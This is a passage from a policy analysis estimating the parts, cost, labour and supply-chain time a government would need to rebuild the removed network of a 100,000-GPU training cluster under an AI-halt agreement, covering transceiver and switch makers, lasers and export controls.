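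The evidence from Meta suggests that cutting bandwidth only in the top layer slows training little if the work is arranged to suit, but cutting it at every network card could reduce training speed by a third to more than half. Neither cut would prevent a government from starting to train. When Araujo and colleagues disconnected four of a network card's eight links, transfers settled at about half speed and recovered soon after the links were restored. A government with this kind of network could probably begin training with half the planes installed and connect the others as more parts arrived.

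## A 100,000-GPU cluster: the parts to replace and the time to fit them

The example here is a cluster of 98,304 H100 GPUs, four times the size of each of Meta's. Patel and Nishball use the same number when describing 100,000-GPU designs. Each GPU has a 400-gigabit network connection, and a 51.2-terabit switch has 128 ports at that speed. These figures are enough to work out how many switches and transceivers a government would have to replace if inspectors took away the whole scale-out network.

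### Counting switches and modules

In a fat tree, a leaf switch uses half of its ports for GPUs and half for links to the layer above. With only two layers, each upper switch can reach at most 128 leaf switches, each serving 64 GPUs, so the network supports at most 8,192 GPUs. A cluster of 98,304 GPUs needs a third layer.

At 64 GPUs per leaf switch, the bottom layer needs 1,536 switches. For full bandwidth, 98,304 links must also run from the bottom layer to the middle one. Middle switches divide their ports in the same way, half down and half up, so there are 1,536 of them too. The top switches have nothing above them and use all 128 ports for links downward, so 768 are enough. If N is the number of GPUs and k the number of ports per switch, then

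switches = 2N/k + 2N/k + N/k = 5N/k = 3,840,

or about one switch for every 26 GPUs.

The network has three sets of N links: from GPUs to leaf switches, from leaf to middle switches, and from middle to top switches. Every link has two ends, which makes 6N ends. N of these are at the GPUs' network cards, and each takes a single-port 400-gigabit module. The other 5N are in switches, where one 800-gigabit module usually serves two 400-gigabit ports, so the switches need 2.5N twin-port modules. Therefore

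modules = N + 2.5N = 3.5N = 344,064.

Published designs follow the same arithmetic. *Opus* (2026), a paper on replacing electrical switches with optical ones, gives a formula for the number of switches in a completely filled three-layer tree, which reduces to 5N/k. It counts one module for each network card and one for each switch port, or 6N before any pairing. Patel and Nishball write that a fourth layer would require 1.33 times as many transceivers, as expected when four sets of links replace three. A smaller, two-layer cluster should need N/k switches in its top layer. *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) describes Nvidia's reference design for 1,024 H100s, which has 16 top switches with 64 ports each, matching N/k.

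The count leaves out the separate switches for storage, management and the front-end network.

### Ways to need fewer parts

Using copper cables on the first hop eliminates the need for N modules at the network cards and N/2 at the leaf switches, leaving 2N, or 196,608. But copper works only over short distances, and many clusters are "rail-optimised", meaning each of a server's eight GPUs connects to a different leaf switch, which can be 50 metres away. The owner of such a cluster would have to move switches and change the layout before using copper. A cluster that already used copper would have lost fewer modules to the inspectors.

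Some operators use fewer modules in the servers instead. Patel and Nishball report that Microsoft and OpenAI use a network card assembly that lets one twin-port module serve two GPUs. This halves the number of server modules to 49,152 and brings the total to 294,912.

Oversubscription saves both modules and switches. With Meta's 7:1 ratio at the top, only a seventh of the links between the middle and top layers remain. Each link removed saves half of a twin-port module at each end, so the total saving is about 84,000 modules. Middle switches can then use 112 ports for links down and 16 for links up, so fewer of them are needed, and the number of switches falls from 3,840 to about 2,524. If the first hop also uses copper, about 112,000 modules are enough, less than a third of the original list.

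The top layer would be unnecessary if the front-end network could carry the traffic between islands of 8,192 GPUs. According to Patel and Nishball, the front-end network of an H100 cluster typically provides 25 to 50 gigabits a second per GPU, or about 3 to 6 gigabytes a second. That is several times the 1 gigabyte a second per GPU that Scher and Thiergart estimate Llama 3.1 405B's gradients required. But irregular storage traffic on the same network can hold up every GPU in the run, and the network may have less capacity between islands than within them. If the front-end network did suffice, 98,304 modules and 2,304 switches would restore the lower layers.

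*Opus* goes further and replaces all the electrical switches with optical circuit switches, which steer light from one fibre to another without converting it to electrical signals. These switches change the connections from one phase of a training step to the next, so the cluster needs only one module per GPU. The design worked on eight GPUs with real optical switches, and in simulations of 2,048 B200s it was about 11% slower than an electrical network. Neither test came near 100,000 GPUs, so a government that needed the cluster quickly would be taking a considerable risk with this design.

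### A Blackwell cluster

Patel and Nishball point out that Nvidia's 72-GPU racks for the newer Blackwell generation have the same ratio of scale-out ports to GPUs as H100 servers. Some investors had expected the demand for optics to fall when Nvidia announced the racks. The connections are now faster, with 800 gigabits a second for each GPU in the largest clusters, and a 51.2-terabit switch has only 64 ports at that speed. Three layers of these switches can serve at most 65,536 GPUs at full bandwidth.

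One of two ways round this limit is the multi-plane design that Araujo and colleagues use, here with eight planes of 100 gigabits. Each switch then has 512 slower ports, so two layers of switches are enough. For 98,304 GPUs this takes 3,072 leaf switches and 1,536 upper ones, or 4,608 in all. The two sets of links have four ends per GPU, and each end needs the capacity of one 800-gigabit module, so the cluster needs four modules per GPU, or 393,216 in total.

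The alternative is a switch with more ports, such as Nvidia's Quantum-X800 InfiniBand switch, which has 144 ports at 800 gigabits a second. Connecting 98,304 GPUs in three layers takes about 3,415 of these switches. The network still needs 344,064 modules, but 245,760 of them are twin-port modules running at 1.6 terabits a second.

Switches with co-packaged optics reduce the number of pluggable modules more than either design does. They need none of their own, so only the 98,304 modules at the network cards remain. However, the government would have to find a supplier of these switches.

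Starting with half of the planes would still require a module in every network card, but only half of the switches and half of the modules in them, for a total of 2,304 switches and 245,760 modules. How much training would slow down depends on the model. *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* estimates the effect of bandwidth from recordings of real training jobs. Grok, a mixture-of-experts model with 314 billion parameters, hardly slowed down on 4,096 GPUs as bandwidth fell, because computation took most of the time. But for Llama 70B on 128 GPUs, cutting bandwidth from 200 to 100 gigabits a second roughly doubled the time per step, and at 20 gigabits a step took almost 30 times as long. Going from 800 to 1,600 gigabits nearly doubled the cost of the network and saved little time. The method ignores congestion, so training on a real network could slow down more than estimated.

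### The price

*Opus* lists reseller prices, most of them from 2026: $719 for a 400-gigabit module, $879 for an 800-gigabit module and $2,099 for a 1.6-terabit module. Switches cost $583 per 400-gigabit port, based on an older 64-port Ethernet switch, and $1,041 per 800-gigabit port, based on the Quantum-X800. Both port prices are therefore proxies for the actual prices in some of the designs below.

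| Network for 98,304 GPUs | Switches | Modules | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, fibre throughout | 3,840 | 344,064 | $573 million |
| H100, copper on the first hop | 3,840 | 196,608 | $459 million |
| H100, copper and 7:1 at the top | 2,524 | 112,000 | $287 million |
| H100, copper and no top layer | 2,304 | 98,304 | $258 million |
| Blackwell, two layers in eight planes | 4,608 | 393,216 | $653 million |
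| Blackwell, four of the eight planes | 2,304 | 245,760 | $370 million |
| Blackwell, three layers of 144-port switches | 3,415 | 344,064 | $1.11 billion |

These totals leave out copper cables, fibre and labour, and are based on the cheaper short-range modules, at least for 400 and 800 gigabits. If every link above the leaf switches in the first design needed single-mode modules at two and a half times the price, the bill would rise by about $260 million, to some $830 million. A buyer of this size would normally get a large discount, but might pay well above the list price if it needed everything within weeks.

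The accelerators cost far more than the network. Patel and Nishball put the servers for a 100,000-GPU H100 cluster at over $4 billion in 2024, so the full replacement network would cost about 14% as much. For newer hardware, *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate of $48.7 billion in capital for 670,000 accelerators at xAI's Memphis site. That is about $73,000 each, or $7.1 billion for 98,304, though the estimate probably includes buildings and power equipment. A Blackwell network would add 9% to 16% to that cost. Even at three times the list price, the network would cost less than half as much as the equipment it brought back into use. Cost alone is therefore unlikely to stop a government that has already paid for the cluster. The more important question is whether manufacturers, who make these modules by the million, could quickly deliver a few hundred thousand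 of the right type.

### How fast builders have worked

Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in a former factory in Memphis, is the best-known example of a cluster built quickly. NVIDIA (2024) reports that the building and its 100,000 GPUs were ready in 122 days, and that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. The network had three layers of Nvidia's SN5600 Ethernet switches, much like the H100 design above.

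Neither figure measures exactly how long the network took to install. The 122 days include work on the building, power and cooling, which a government wouldn't have to repeat in an intact data centre. The 19 days include installing the servers, which would also be in place already. But the 19 days may understate the work, because NVIDIA doesn't specify how many of the GPUs were in use when training began, and crews may have run cables before the racks arrived. The source is also an NVIDIA press release about its own product. The figures suggest that a well-prepared team can bring a large part of such a network into use in about three weeks, and that four months is a generous upper limit for all of it.

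More recent construction has added GPUs faster. Colossus 2, xAI's next cluster, grows in steps of 110,000 GPUs. According to the Russian news report *В крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска* (Jin, 2026), Musk explained that the number of fibres that fit into the central switch determines the size of a step. At the end of September 2026, his schedule was for 220,000 GPUs to start full operation within a week, another 220,000 in November and another 220,000 by the end of December. The last two batches would mean adding about 4,900 GPUs a day. At that rate, 98,304 GPUs would take 20 days, but crews can prepare several batches at once, so any one batch may take longer than the rate suggests.

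Power is a separate constraint on such projects. Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, reports that SpaceXAI is building a 1.2-gigawatt power plant to bring all its systems online. A data centre that kept serving models under an agreement would already have its power supply.

### The work of refitting

A team of 500 technicians, each working ten hours a day, could install the 344,064 modules and 3,840 switches of the H100 design in about five days. This rough estimate of 25,000 hours of work assumes that it takes three minutes to clean a fibre end, insert a module and connect it, and two hours to mount and start a switch.

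If inspectors had also removed the fibre, or if the new modules needed a different kind, technicians would have to run up to 294,912 new links. At half an hour each, this would add about 147,000 hours of work and bring the whole job to about 35 days. Bundled cables would shorten that time, and crowded cable trays would lengthen it. Patel and Nishball describe the initial cabling of a rail-optimised cluster as extremely time-consuming because the two ends of a link are so far apart. Multi-plane networks are even more complicated to cable because the fibres from one module go to several switches. Khashab and colleagues use passive "shuffle boxes" to sort these fibres and reduce the cabling. If an agreement left the boxes and fibre in the building, technicians would avoid much of this slow work.

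Technicians may also have to repair links after fitting the parts. Khashab and colleagues describe how construction dust gets into optical connectors, causing links to fail to start, corrupt data or repeatedly drop and reconnect ("flapping"). Cleaning the fibre ends often fixes these faults. If one link in twenty failed its first test and each repair took two hours, the same 500 technicians would need six more days.

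Commercial operators allow more time for testing. Patel and Nishball recommend running a new cluster at high temperature for three to four weeks at the factory to expose weak components. Delivery and set-up at the data centre take another two weeks, followed by two or three days of tests. Their advice is for clusters of a few thousand GPUs at most, but most of the factory test concerns the servers, which in a refitted cluster would already have run for months or years. Only the new network parts would be untested, so a government could skip the factory test and accept more failures in the first weeks of training.

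### Early failures

Those failures would be frequent because there are so many parts. Patel and Nishball assume that a link between a network card and a leaf switch fails once in five years on average. With 100,000 such links, the first failure comes after about 26 minutes. They calculate that a cluster would spend more time restarting than training if it had to go back to its last saved copy of the model after each failure. Leading developers avoid most of this delay by copying the lost data from the memory of other GPUs.

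*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives an industry projection that some link would flap about every 48 seconds in a cluster with ten million optical modules. At the same rate, a cluster with 344,064 modules would have one flap every 23 minutes. Neither figure is a measurement, and brand-new parts may do worse. According to Patel and Nishball, a top operator of 512 H100s has a failure of some kind about once a week. At the same rate per GPU, a cluster of 98,304 would have one every 52 minutes, even after its early problems were over.

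A cluster's network cards and switches determine whether it has to be nearly perfect before training can begin. With ordinary RoCE, a broken link at a network card leaves its GPU with no other route, and the whole server drops out. OpenAI's MRC protocol tolerates far more faults. Araujo and colleagues started a 75,000-GPU training job without giving the network cards information about which links between switches were broken, and packet losses fell below one per second per card within a couple of minutes. Technicians now leave flapping links between switches in service and repair them when convenient.

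Faults in the first hop, the links to the GPUs, are harder to tolerate. OpenAI makes sure that every port on every network card works before a job starts, and if the module in a card fails, all of the card's links go down together. A refitting crew would therefore do best to finish these links first and leave some faults in the upper layers for later. Nvidia's Spectrum-X allows the same approach. Khashab and colleagues found that its delays rose by only 7% when a tenth of the links between switches had failed. In their tests, conventional Ethernet lost more bandwidth than the failed links accounted for.

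A practised crew could refit the example cluster in about three weeks if the fibre was still in place, or about seven if it had to be replaced, allowing two weeks for testing and repairs. Too few technicians or unfamiliar switches could add weeks to either figure. Training could start on part of the cluster while the crew connected the rest. Two islands of 8,192 GPUs each, a sixth of the total, would be enough for a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's.

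## The transceiver industry in 2025 and 2026

The H100 design of the example cluster needs 344,064 modules, and crews can't finish the refit until they arrive. How soon a government could get that many depends on how many the industry makes, who makes them, and how much of the output other buyers have already reserved.

### How many modules the industry ships

The market research firm Cignal AI (2026) estimates that manufacturers shipped over 42 million data-centre modules of 400 gigabits a second or faster in 2025, over 80% more than in 2024. By its count, quarterly shipments first exceeded 10 million in the third quarter of 2025 and reached almost 20 million in the first quarter of 2026, 145% more than a year earlier. Most of these were 800-gigabit modules. The firm expects shipments of that type to more than double over the year, and shipments of 1.6-terabit modules, which only began to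 grow in late 2025, to pass 10 million.

Forecasts for this industry have been too low. In January 2026 Cignal AI expected revenue from data-centre optics to reach about $30 billion a year in 2029. Revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was already $7.7 billion, an annual rate of about $31 billion.

The second quarter of 2026 is the latest with published results for the whole industry. The summary in Cignal AI's *3Q26 Vendor Reports and Key Takeaways* (2026) reports record revenue, with growth led by 800-gigabit modules, but doesn't give the number of modules shipped. That number can be roughly estimated from the accounts of Zhongji InnoLight, the largest maker. Its revenue was 19.5 billion yuan in the first quarter and 41.8 billion in the first half, so it grew about 14% from the first quarter to the second. If the rest of the industry grew at that rate and prices held steady, makers shipped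 nearly 23 million modules in the second quarter.

Other analysts give different totals, mostly because they count different things. TrendForce's *AI Data Centers Ignite a Laser Shortage Wave* (2025) puts shipments at 24 million in 2025 and nearly 63 million in 2026, but counts only modules of 800 gigabits and faster. The 2025 figure is consistent with Cignal AI's total, because subtracting it would leave about 18 million modules at 400 gigabits. Yole Group's *Optical transceivers at the chokepoint of AI growth and supply chain constraints* forecasts about 150 million modules of 800 gigabits and faster "in 2026 and 2027". If that is the total for both years, the average of 75 million a year is close to TrendForce's forecast. If it is the figure for each year, Yole's 2026 forecast is more than twice TrendForce's.

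### One cluster in days of output

The industry ships almost 20 million modules a quarter, or about 222,000 a day. The 344,064 modules for the H100 cluster are about a day and a half of world output, or three days at the average rate for 2025. The multi-plane Blackwell network needs 393,216 modules, just under two days of current output, and the H100 network with copper cables and a thin top layer needs half a day's. A quarter's output is enough for 58 clusters of the full H100 design.

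Supply also depends on the type of module. Of the 344,064 modules, 245,760 run at 800 gigabits. Makers shipped more than 10 million of these in the first quarter, so the cluster needs at most 2.2 days of output. The Blackwell design with 144-port switches needs the same number of 1.6-terabit modules, which would take nine days to make at 10 million a year. Lasers for the 1.6-terabit modules are also harder to get. Each of a module's eight lanes carries 200 gigabits a second, and lasers of that speed made up only about 5% of the modulated lasers that Lumentum, a leading American maker, shipped in one recent quarter. Semiconductor Today reports that Lumentum aimed to raise that share to 25% by the end of 2026.

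A government that obtained a tenth of all deliveries would have the full set for the H100 cluster in about 15 days, or in five months if it obtained a hundredth. The share it could claim depends largely on where the makers are and whom they supply.

### InnoLight, Eoptolink and Coherent

InnoLight began in Suzhou in 2008. Its founder, Liu Sheng, had studied in the United States, and in 2017 the firm merged with a company that originally made washing machine motors, according to The Wire China's *Zhongji Innolight* (2026). Cignal AI's *FCC Ban on New Chinese Optical Modules* (2026) reports that InnoLight earned $2.6 billion from data-centre optics in the first quarter of 2026, which was 34% of the world total, up from 25% a year earlier.

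Zhongji Innolight delivered 7.5 million modules in 2023, 14.6 million in 2024, 21.1 million in 2025 and 9 million in the first quarter of 2026, including slower ones (Lau, 2026, *IPO fundraising leader Zhongji Innolight stumbles in trading debut*). The company listed its shares in Hong Kong in July 2026. TrendForce's *ZJ Innolight Debuts on HKEX in Record IPO* (2026) reports that about 30% of the proceeds, some $2 billion, will go towards capacity for another 50 million high-end modules a year within three years. This added capacity is more than the whole industry shipped at 400 gigabits and above in 2025.

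Zhongji InnoLight's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) lists factories in mainland China (Suzhou, Tongling and Chengdu), Taiwan and Thailand. Customers outside mainland China provided 94.8% of the company's revenue in that half-year. DealStreetAsia's *China's Zhongji Innolight moves closer to HK listing* (2026), citing the company's prospectus, reports that the United States accounted for 61.7% of revenue in the first quarter. The American defence department added InnoLight to its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026. The listing does not forbid American firms to buy from the company, and InnoLight said it had seen no material loss of orders.

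Eoptolink, based in Chengdu, has risen even faster. It ranked seventh in the world in 2022, according to The Next Web's *Eoptolink files for Hong Kong listing that could raise up to $5bn*, and was second by revenue in 2025. Its revenue of $1.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026 was about 14% of the market. The Next Web's *The AI boom's least glamorous winner just filed for a $5bn listing* (2026) lists Google, Microsoft and Amazon among its customers. Exports account for 96% of its revenue. Cignal AI notes that InnoLight and other Chinese makers have been adding capacity quickly in Thailand and Indonesia.

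Coherent, an American company, came third in 2025. It makes lasers as well as assembling transceivers, and sells lasers to other companies. Some of its factories are in China. In June 2026 it began an expansion in Texas, backed by a $2 billion commitment from Nvidia. The expansion will quadruple Coherent's capacity for making laser wafers once it is fully running.

Many smaller firms rank below these three, and most of them are Chinese. Seven of the ten largest module makers are Chinese, according to a ranking by the research firm LightCounting cited in the Chinese news report *从光模块到光传输，AI竞赛为何离不开中国供应链？* (李, 2026). Cignal AI estimates that firms headquartered in China earn about 60% of all revenue from data-centre optics.

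These shares allow a rough calculation of how long different groups of suppliers and customers would need to accumulate a full set of modules for the H100 cluster.

| Source of modules | Modules a day | Days to reach 344,064 |
|---|---|---|
| All makers, 2025 average | 115,000 | 3.0 |
| All makers, early 2026 | 222,000 | 1.5 |
| InnoLight, all customers | 100,000 | 3.4 |
| InnoLight, American customers only | 62,000 | 5.6 |
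| InnoLight, mainland Chinese customers only | 5,200 | 66 |
| All makers based outside China | 89,000 | 3.9 |

The last four rows are less certain than the first two. InnoLight's total includes modules too slow for the cluster. The rows for its American and Chinese customers, and the one for makers outside China, divide modules in proportion to revenue, which assumes that every customer paid the same price. The row for makers outside China is probably much too optimistic, because their revenue includes lasers that they sell to Chinese assemblers. Small American makers could not fill the gap alone. Applied Optoelectronics had $81 million in revenue from data-centre optics in the first quarter. At the industry's average revenue of about $385 per module, it would need five months to make 344,064 modules. At the reseller prices used earlier for the cost of the network, it would need almost eleven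 months.

Little of InnoLight's output stays in mainland China, as the row for customers there shows. If the Chinese government wanted modules quickly, it would have to divert exports, and it could presumably order the factories on its own territory to do so.

### Inside a module

An 800-gigabit module handles eight lanes of data at 100 gigabits a second each. A digital signal processor (DSP) cleans up the electrical signals, and a driver chip amplifies them. The amplified signals control a modulator, which varies the brightness of a laser beam to carry the data. Lenses and couplers guide the beam into the fibre, and an isolator stops reflected light from disturbing the laser. A photodiode turns incoming light into a weak current, an amplifier strengthens it, and the DSP recovers the data. InnoLight's half-year report puts the optical and electrical chips at more than half the material cost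 of a fast module, and passive parts, such as lenses and isolators, at 10% to 20%.

Makers can produce the modulated light in two main ways. An electro-absorption modulated laser (EML) combines a laser and a modulator on one chip, and a module usually needs one EML per lane. Silicon photonics uses a separate continuous-wave (CW) laser to supply steady light. A silicon chip splits that light among several lanes and modulates each one, so the module needs fewer lasers.

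Both kinds of laser require indium phosphide. Silicon can guide, split and modulate light but cannot produce it efficiently. The Chinese news report *InP短缺将比内存更严峻* (许) explains that this is because electrons readily release energy as light in indium phosphide but not in silicon. It also cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that laser makers still mostly use wafers 2 to 4 inches across, compared with 12 inches for silicon chips. A 12-inch wafer has 9 to 36 times the area, so a laser factory has to process many more wafers to make the same area of chips.

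Few companies make the lasers. Semiconductor Today's *AI data-center expansion to drive monthly capacity of EML and CW-DFB lasers* reports TrendForce's estimates for 2026. Lumentum, Broadcom and Mitsubishi Electric hold about 72% of the EML market. Broadcom and Sumitomo Electric lead in CW lasers, and together with Coherent and the Taiwanese firms LandMark and LuxNet they have about 74% of capacity. TrendForce expects combined monthly capacity for both types to double during the year to about 50.7 million lasers.

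With one EML per 100-gigabit lane, the example cluster's modules contain about 2.4 million lasers. At the expanded capacity, producing them would take a day and a half, almost the same as for the finished modules, and silicon photonics would reduce the number of lasers needed. The laser shortage limits how fast the industry can grow, but a single cluster needs a very small part of current output.

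The signal processors come mainly from Marvell and Broadcom, both American. Converge Digest reports that Marvell has shipped 800-gigabit processors at scale and begun volume shipments for 1.6-terabit modules. Cignal AI reports that MaxLinear, another supplier, has delayed production of its 1.6-terabit version.

A government short of one part could sometimes choose a design that avoids it. Some 800-gigabit modules, including several from InnoLight, leave out the DSP and rely on the switch chip and network card to clean up the signal, although both must support this. Modules for links of up to about 100 metres can use cheaper lasers called VCSELs, which do not need indium phosphide. Lightwave's *AI scale-up raises the stakes for transceivers and CPO adoption* notes that the VCSEL market recovered from its own shortage in mid-2024, when Nvidia moved away from VCSEL modules. These modules need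 multi-mode fibre, however. If the building has single-mode fibre, technicians would have to run new cables, which could add about a month to the refit.

### Lasers or assembly lines

Analysts disagree about which stage holds the industry back. TrendForce's *Global AI Optical Transceiver Market to Reach US$26 Billion in 2026* (2026) lists component shortages first, above all in EMLs and CW lasers, because laser makers have already allocated their capacity to particular customers. It also cites the difficulty of aligning optical parts precisely at high volume and of keeping modules cool. By July, TrendForce thought the main constraint had moved further up the supply chain, to the indium phosphide wafers that laser makers start from.

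Laser makers also report a shortage. Lumentum runs five indium phosphide factories and still ships over 30% less than customers want, according to its chief executive, Michael Hurlston. He expects the shortage to become worse than the one in memory chips. IEEE ComSoc's *Impact of optical component shortages & bottlenecks explained* puts demand for fast data-centre optics in general about 30% above supply.

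One estimate of the wafer shortage is much larger. 李 cites industry figures for 2026 that put demand at 2.6 to 3 million wafers and effective capacity at about 750,000. If laser makers could get only a quarter of the wafers they needed, it is hard to see how module shipments could have more than doubled in a year. Some of that demand may be for future projects or come from duplicate orders placed with several suppliers, so the 30% figures are probably a better guide to the actual shortage.

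Cignal AI, by contrast, considers assembly the hardest stage to expand. It says that lasers are scarce but new capacity is coming. Assembling and testing modules takes trained staff, production lines and approval from customers, and the contract manufacturer Fabrinet would need years to replace the output of InnoLight, Eoptolink and a third Chinese maker, HG Genuine.

The two firms largely address different questions. TrendForce examines what limits growth in world production, while Cignal AI was considering what would happen if American customers lost their Chinese suppliers. Both answers matter here because which stage of production is scarce depends on which government is trying to rebuild its cluster. China has the assembly lines, so its concern would be lasers and signal processors, while the United States has good access to those components but relatively few factories that could assemble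 them into modules.

### What each side could withhold

In August 2026, Reuters reported that the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese transceiver models (*Trump administration drafting ban on Chinese data center devices, sources say*). Cignal AI doubted that such a ban would last. It estimated that the ban would cover roughly half of the world's module manufacturing capacity, and predicted higher prices, longer waits and slower construction of American data centres. 李 quotes an analyst at the research firm Omdia who also thinks that new American factories could not replace Asian production in the short term.

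China has some control over materials as well as assembly. It has restricted exports of indium phosphide since February 2025. *China squeezes InP supplies, jolting US-Taiwan optics chain* (Yang, 2026) reports that this has led to shortages, delayed export licences and sharply higher prices. Cignal AI says that China supplies much of the world's packaging and many of its passive parts, and that Chinese controls on rare earths could stop the production of isolators.

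American and Japanese firms have their own leverage over Chinese assemblers. InnoLight acknowledges in its half-year report that the suppliers of electrical chips rated at 200 gigabits and above are mainly overseas. Marvell's acquisition of Lumentum, which Cignal AI covered in November 2026, further concentrates control over the key parts by putting one of the two main makers of signal processors and the leading maker of EMLs under the same American owner. China is trying to catch up. Yunnan Germanium plans to triple its annual capacity to 450,000 indium phosphide wafers, but TrendForce expects the wafers to go mainly into slower modules and telecom parts.

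Neither side could use this leverage quickly enough to block a single cluster. If Washington cut off lasers and signal processors the day China broke the agreement, Chinese assemblers could continue until their stocks ran out. InnoLight makes as many modules as the cluster needs in about three and a half days, so a week's supply of parts would be enough. The company is setting aside part of its Hong Kong proceeds for strategic stocks of materials such as laser chips. If Beijing stopped exports instead, American buyers could still use modules already in the country and try to get more from plants outside China. InnoLight's factories in Thailand and Taiwan are beyond Beijing's direct control, although the company is Chinese and might have to obey. A long cut-off would matter much more to a government that wanted to rebuild dozens of clusters.

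An agreement could try to monitor the supply of replacements at the laser factories, much as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would monitor AI chips from the point of fabrication. Seven companies, most of them based in the United States, Japan or Taiwan, have about three-quarters of the capacity for both types of laser. The remaining quarter amounts to over 13 million lasers a month, enough for more than five clusters of the full H100 design if the smaller makers' lasers were good enough. Inspectors would therefore have to cover the smaller makers too, and would still need a way to trace the assembled modules.

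### How far ahead buyers have reserved supply

InnoLight makes most of its modules to order, so it is unlikely to have hundreds of thousands of unsold ones. A new customer also has to approve the supplier and then each product before regular deliveries begin. A government in a hurry could skip that approval and accept more faulty modules, but it would still need a place in the maker's production schedule.

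Large customers have already taken many of those places. Operators and cloud companies used to buy optics project by project, but 李 reports that more and more of them now reserve what they need for the next one to two years. InnoLight has multi-year agreements with its own suppliers. In December 2025, TrendForce reported that Nvidia had secured so much EML capacity that lead times stretched beyond 2027. James (2026), in *Lumentum CEO warns of impending bottleneck on critical material*, reports that Nvidia invested $2 billion each in Lumentum and Coherent. Together they hold most of the world's indium phosphide capacity.

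The long lead times apply to lasers, so a module maker that has already secured its lasers can deliver much sooner. They still indicate that a newcomer would find little spare supply. Lightwave reported that LightCounting expected the shortages to ease by mid-2026, with perhaps a flat quarter or two late in the year. But in late November, *Inside the indium phosphide squeeze and the optical boom* (Uko, 2026) still described indium phosphide as tightly constrained. A halt to frontier training might itself free up some supply by reducing demand for new clusters.

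The waiting list is a much smaller obstacle for a government whose own companies are at the front of it. The owner of a sealed cluster may well be a large cloud company with modules on order for its next data centre, and it could send those to the sealed cluster instead. If InnoLight's American customers pay average prices, InnoLight alone delivers enough modules to them in less than six days to supply the whole H100 network. If the American government took a quarter of those deliveries, it would have a full set in a little over three weeks, provided that China let the deliveries continue.

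A country without large cloud companies or module factories would have a harder time. It would have to outbid customers who hold contracts, buy from resellers in smaller lots, or persuade another government to share its supply. If it placed ordinary orders after deciding to break the agreement, it might wait a year or more.

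## Ethernet switches in 2026: many suppliers and long waits

The full H100 design also needs 3,840 switches of the 51.2-terabit class. About a dozen brands sell them, but in 2026 many buyers wait months for delivery. How long a government would wait depends on what causes these delays and on how many suitable switches already exist.

### Chips, boxes and software

The three main layers of a switch may come from different companies. The switch chip reads the address on each packet and sends the packet out through the right port. Broadcom, Nvidia, Marvell and Cisco design most of the fastest chips, and Huawei also has its own. A manufacturer builds a box around the chip, with a circuit board, power supplies, fans and cages for the transceivers. An operating system controls the ports and chooses the routes.

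Nvidia and Cisco sell complete switches with their own chips and software. Arista, an American firm, buys its chips, mainly from Broadcom, and competes on software. Fierce Network's *'AI tailwind' keeps Arista at No. 1 spot in data center switching* reports that one operating system, EOS, runs on all of Arista's switches, from small office models to the fastest AI models. Arista's second-quarter accounts, *Form 10-Q* (2026), state that contract manufacturers buy the components and assemble most of its products. Celestica in Canada and Accton in Taiwan are contract manufacturers that also design their own switches and sell them directly to cloud companies.

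Rivals increasingly use each other's parts. Lerner and Aragon (2026) note in *Market Guide for Data Center Switching*, written for the research firm Gartner, that Cisco now offers Nvidia's Spectrum chips in some of its switches and that Dell resells Nvidia's Spectrum-X system alongside its own products. They also list several new makers of AI switches, including Aria Networks, Upscale and Nexthop.

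The owner of a switch doesn't always have to use the maker's software. Microsoft developed SONiC, an open operating system for switches, and the Linux Foundation now runs the project. Lerner and Aragon estimate that over 2,500 organisations use it in production. A government that lost a maker's support could install SONiC on many models. Lerner and Aragon warn that SONiC is not a like-for-like replacement for commercial software, and advise companies to build a separate network for it. The need for a separate network would hardly matter in a refit, because the whole scale-out network would be new.

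### Who supplies AI clusters

Ethernet overtook InfiniBand in AI clusters within about two years. IEEE ComSoc puts InfiniBand's share of the switch market at about 80% in 2023, which can only refer to AI clusters, because Ethernet already dominated ordinary data centres. The market research firm Dell'Oro Group reports in *AI Back-End Networks Continue Their Shift to Ethernet* (2025) that Ethernet accounted for more than two-thirds of spending on switches for AI clusters in the first three quarters of 2025, up from under 50% a year earlier. The firm's *Ethernet More Than Doubles Size of InfiniBand as the Leading Fabric* (2026) gives the same share for all of 2025 and lists Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and xAI among the companies adopting Ethernet.

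InfiniBand sales more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, while Ethernet kept about two-thirds of the market, according to Dell'Oro Group's *Ethernet Extends Lead in AI Scale-Out Networks Despite Strong InfiniBand Rebound* (2026). Dell'Oro thinks much of this InfiniBand demand came from owners upgrading existing clusters. Such upgrades leave behind used switches, many of which presumably still work.

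Celestica and Nvidia together made about half of all Ethernet switch sales to AI clusters in 2025, and Arista came third. Dell'Oro Group again ranked Celestica first in the second quarter of 2026, closely followed by Nvidia, with Arista third and Cisco fourth. The order is different for data-centre switches as a whole. IDC's *NVIDIA Becomes #1 in Datacenter Ethernet Switching* (2026) gives Nvidia 21.5% of the $10.0 billion spent on them in the first quarter, and Arista 20.7%. Cisco's share works out at about 18%. If one of these companies refused to supply a government, the government could therefore turn to several others.

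### The same chips under different brands

The choice of chips is much narrower. Celestica and Arista both build their fastest switches mainly around Broadcom's chips, so an American order that stopped Broadcom's exports would affect both. Broadcom, Nvidia, Marvell and Cisco are all American, and TSMC makes the current top chips for all four. Lerner and Aragon report that distrust of American vendors is leading organisations in Europe, Canada, Australia and elsewhere to look for switches from other countries. But those switches are still likely to contain American chips.

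One cluster needs few of these chips. The H100 design uses 3,840, one for each 51.2-terabit switch. A 300-millimetre wafer holds about 60 chips of the largest size a lithography machine can print, so 128 wafers would yield enough even if half the chips were faulty.

If an agreement already had inspectors at TSMC to monitor AI chips, they could count switch chips too. This would make it hard for a government to secretly order a large reserve of new switches. The count wouldn't cover switches already in warehouses and data centres.

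### How long buyers wait

In November 2025, Converge Digest reported that Arista's components took 38 to 52 weeks to arrive. In 2026, according to Fierce Network, Arista warned of wafer shortages, suppliers withdrawing promised deliveries, and lead times beyond 52 weeks. These lead times are for parts delivered to Arista, so a customer may get a switch sooner if Arista already has the parts, or later if other customers are ahead.

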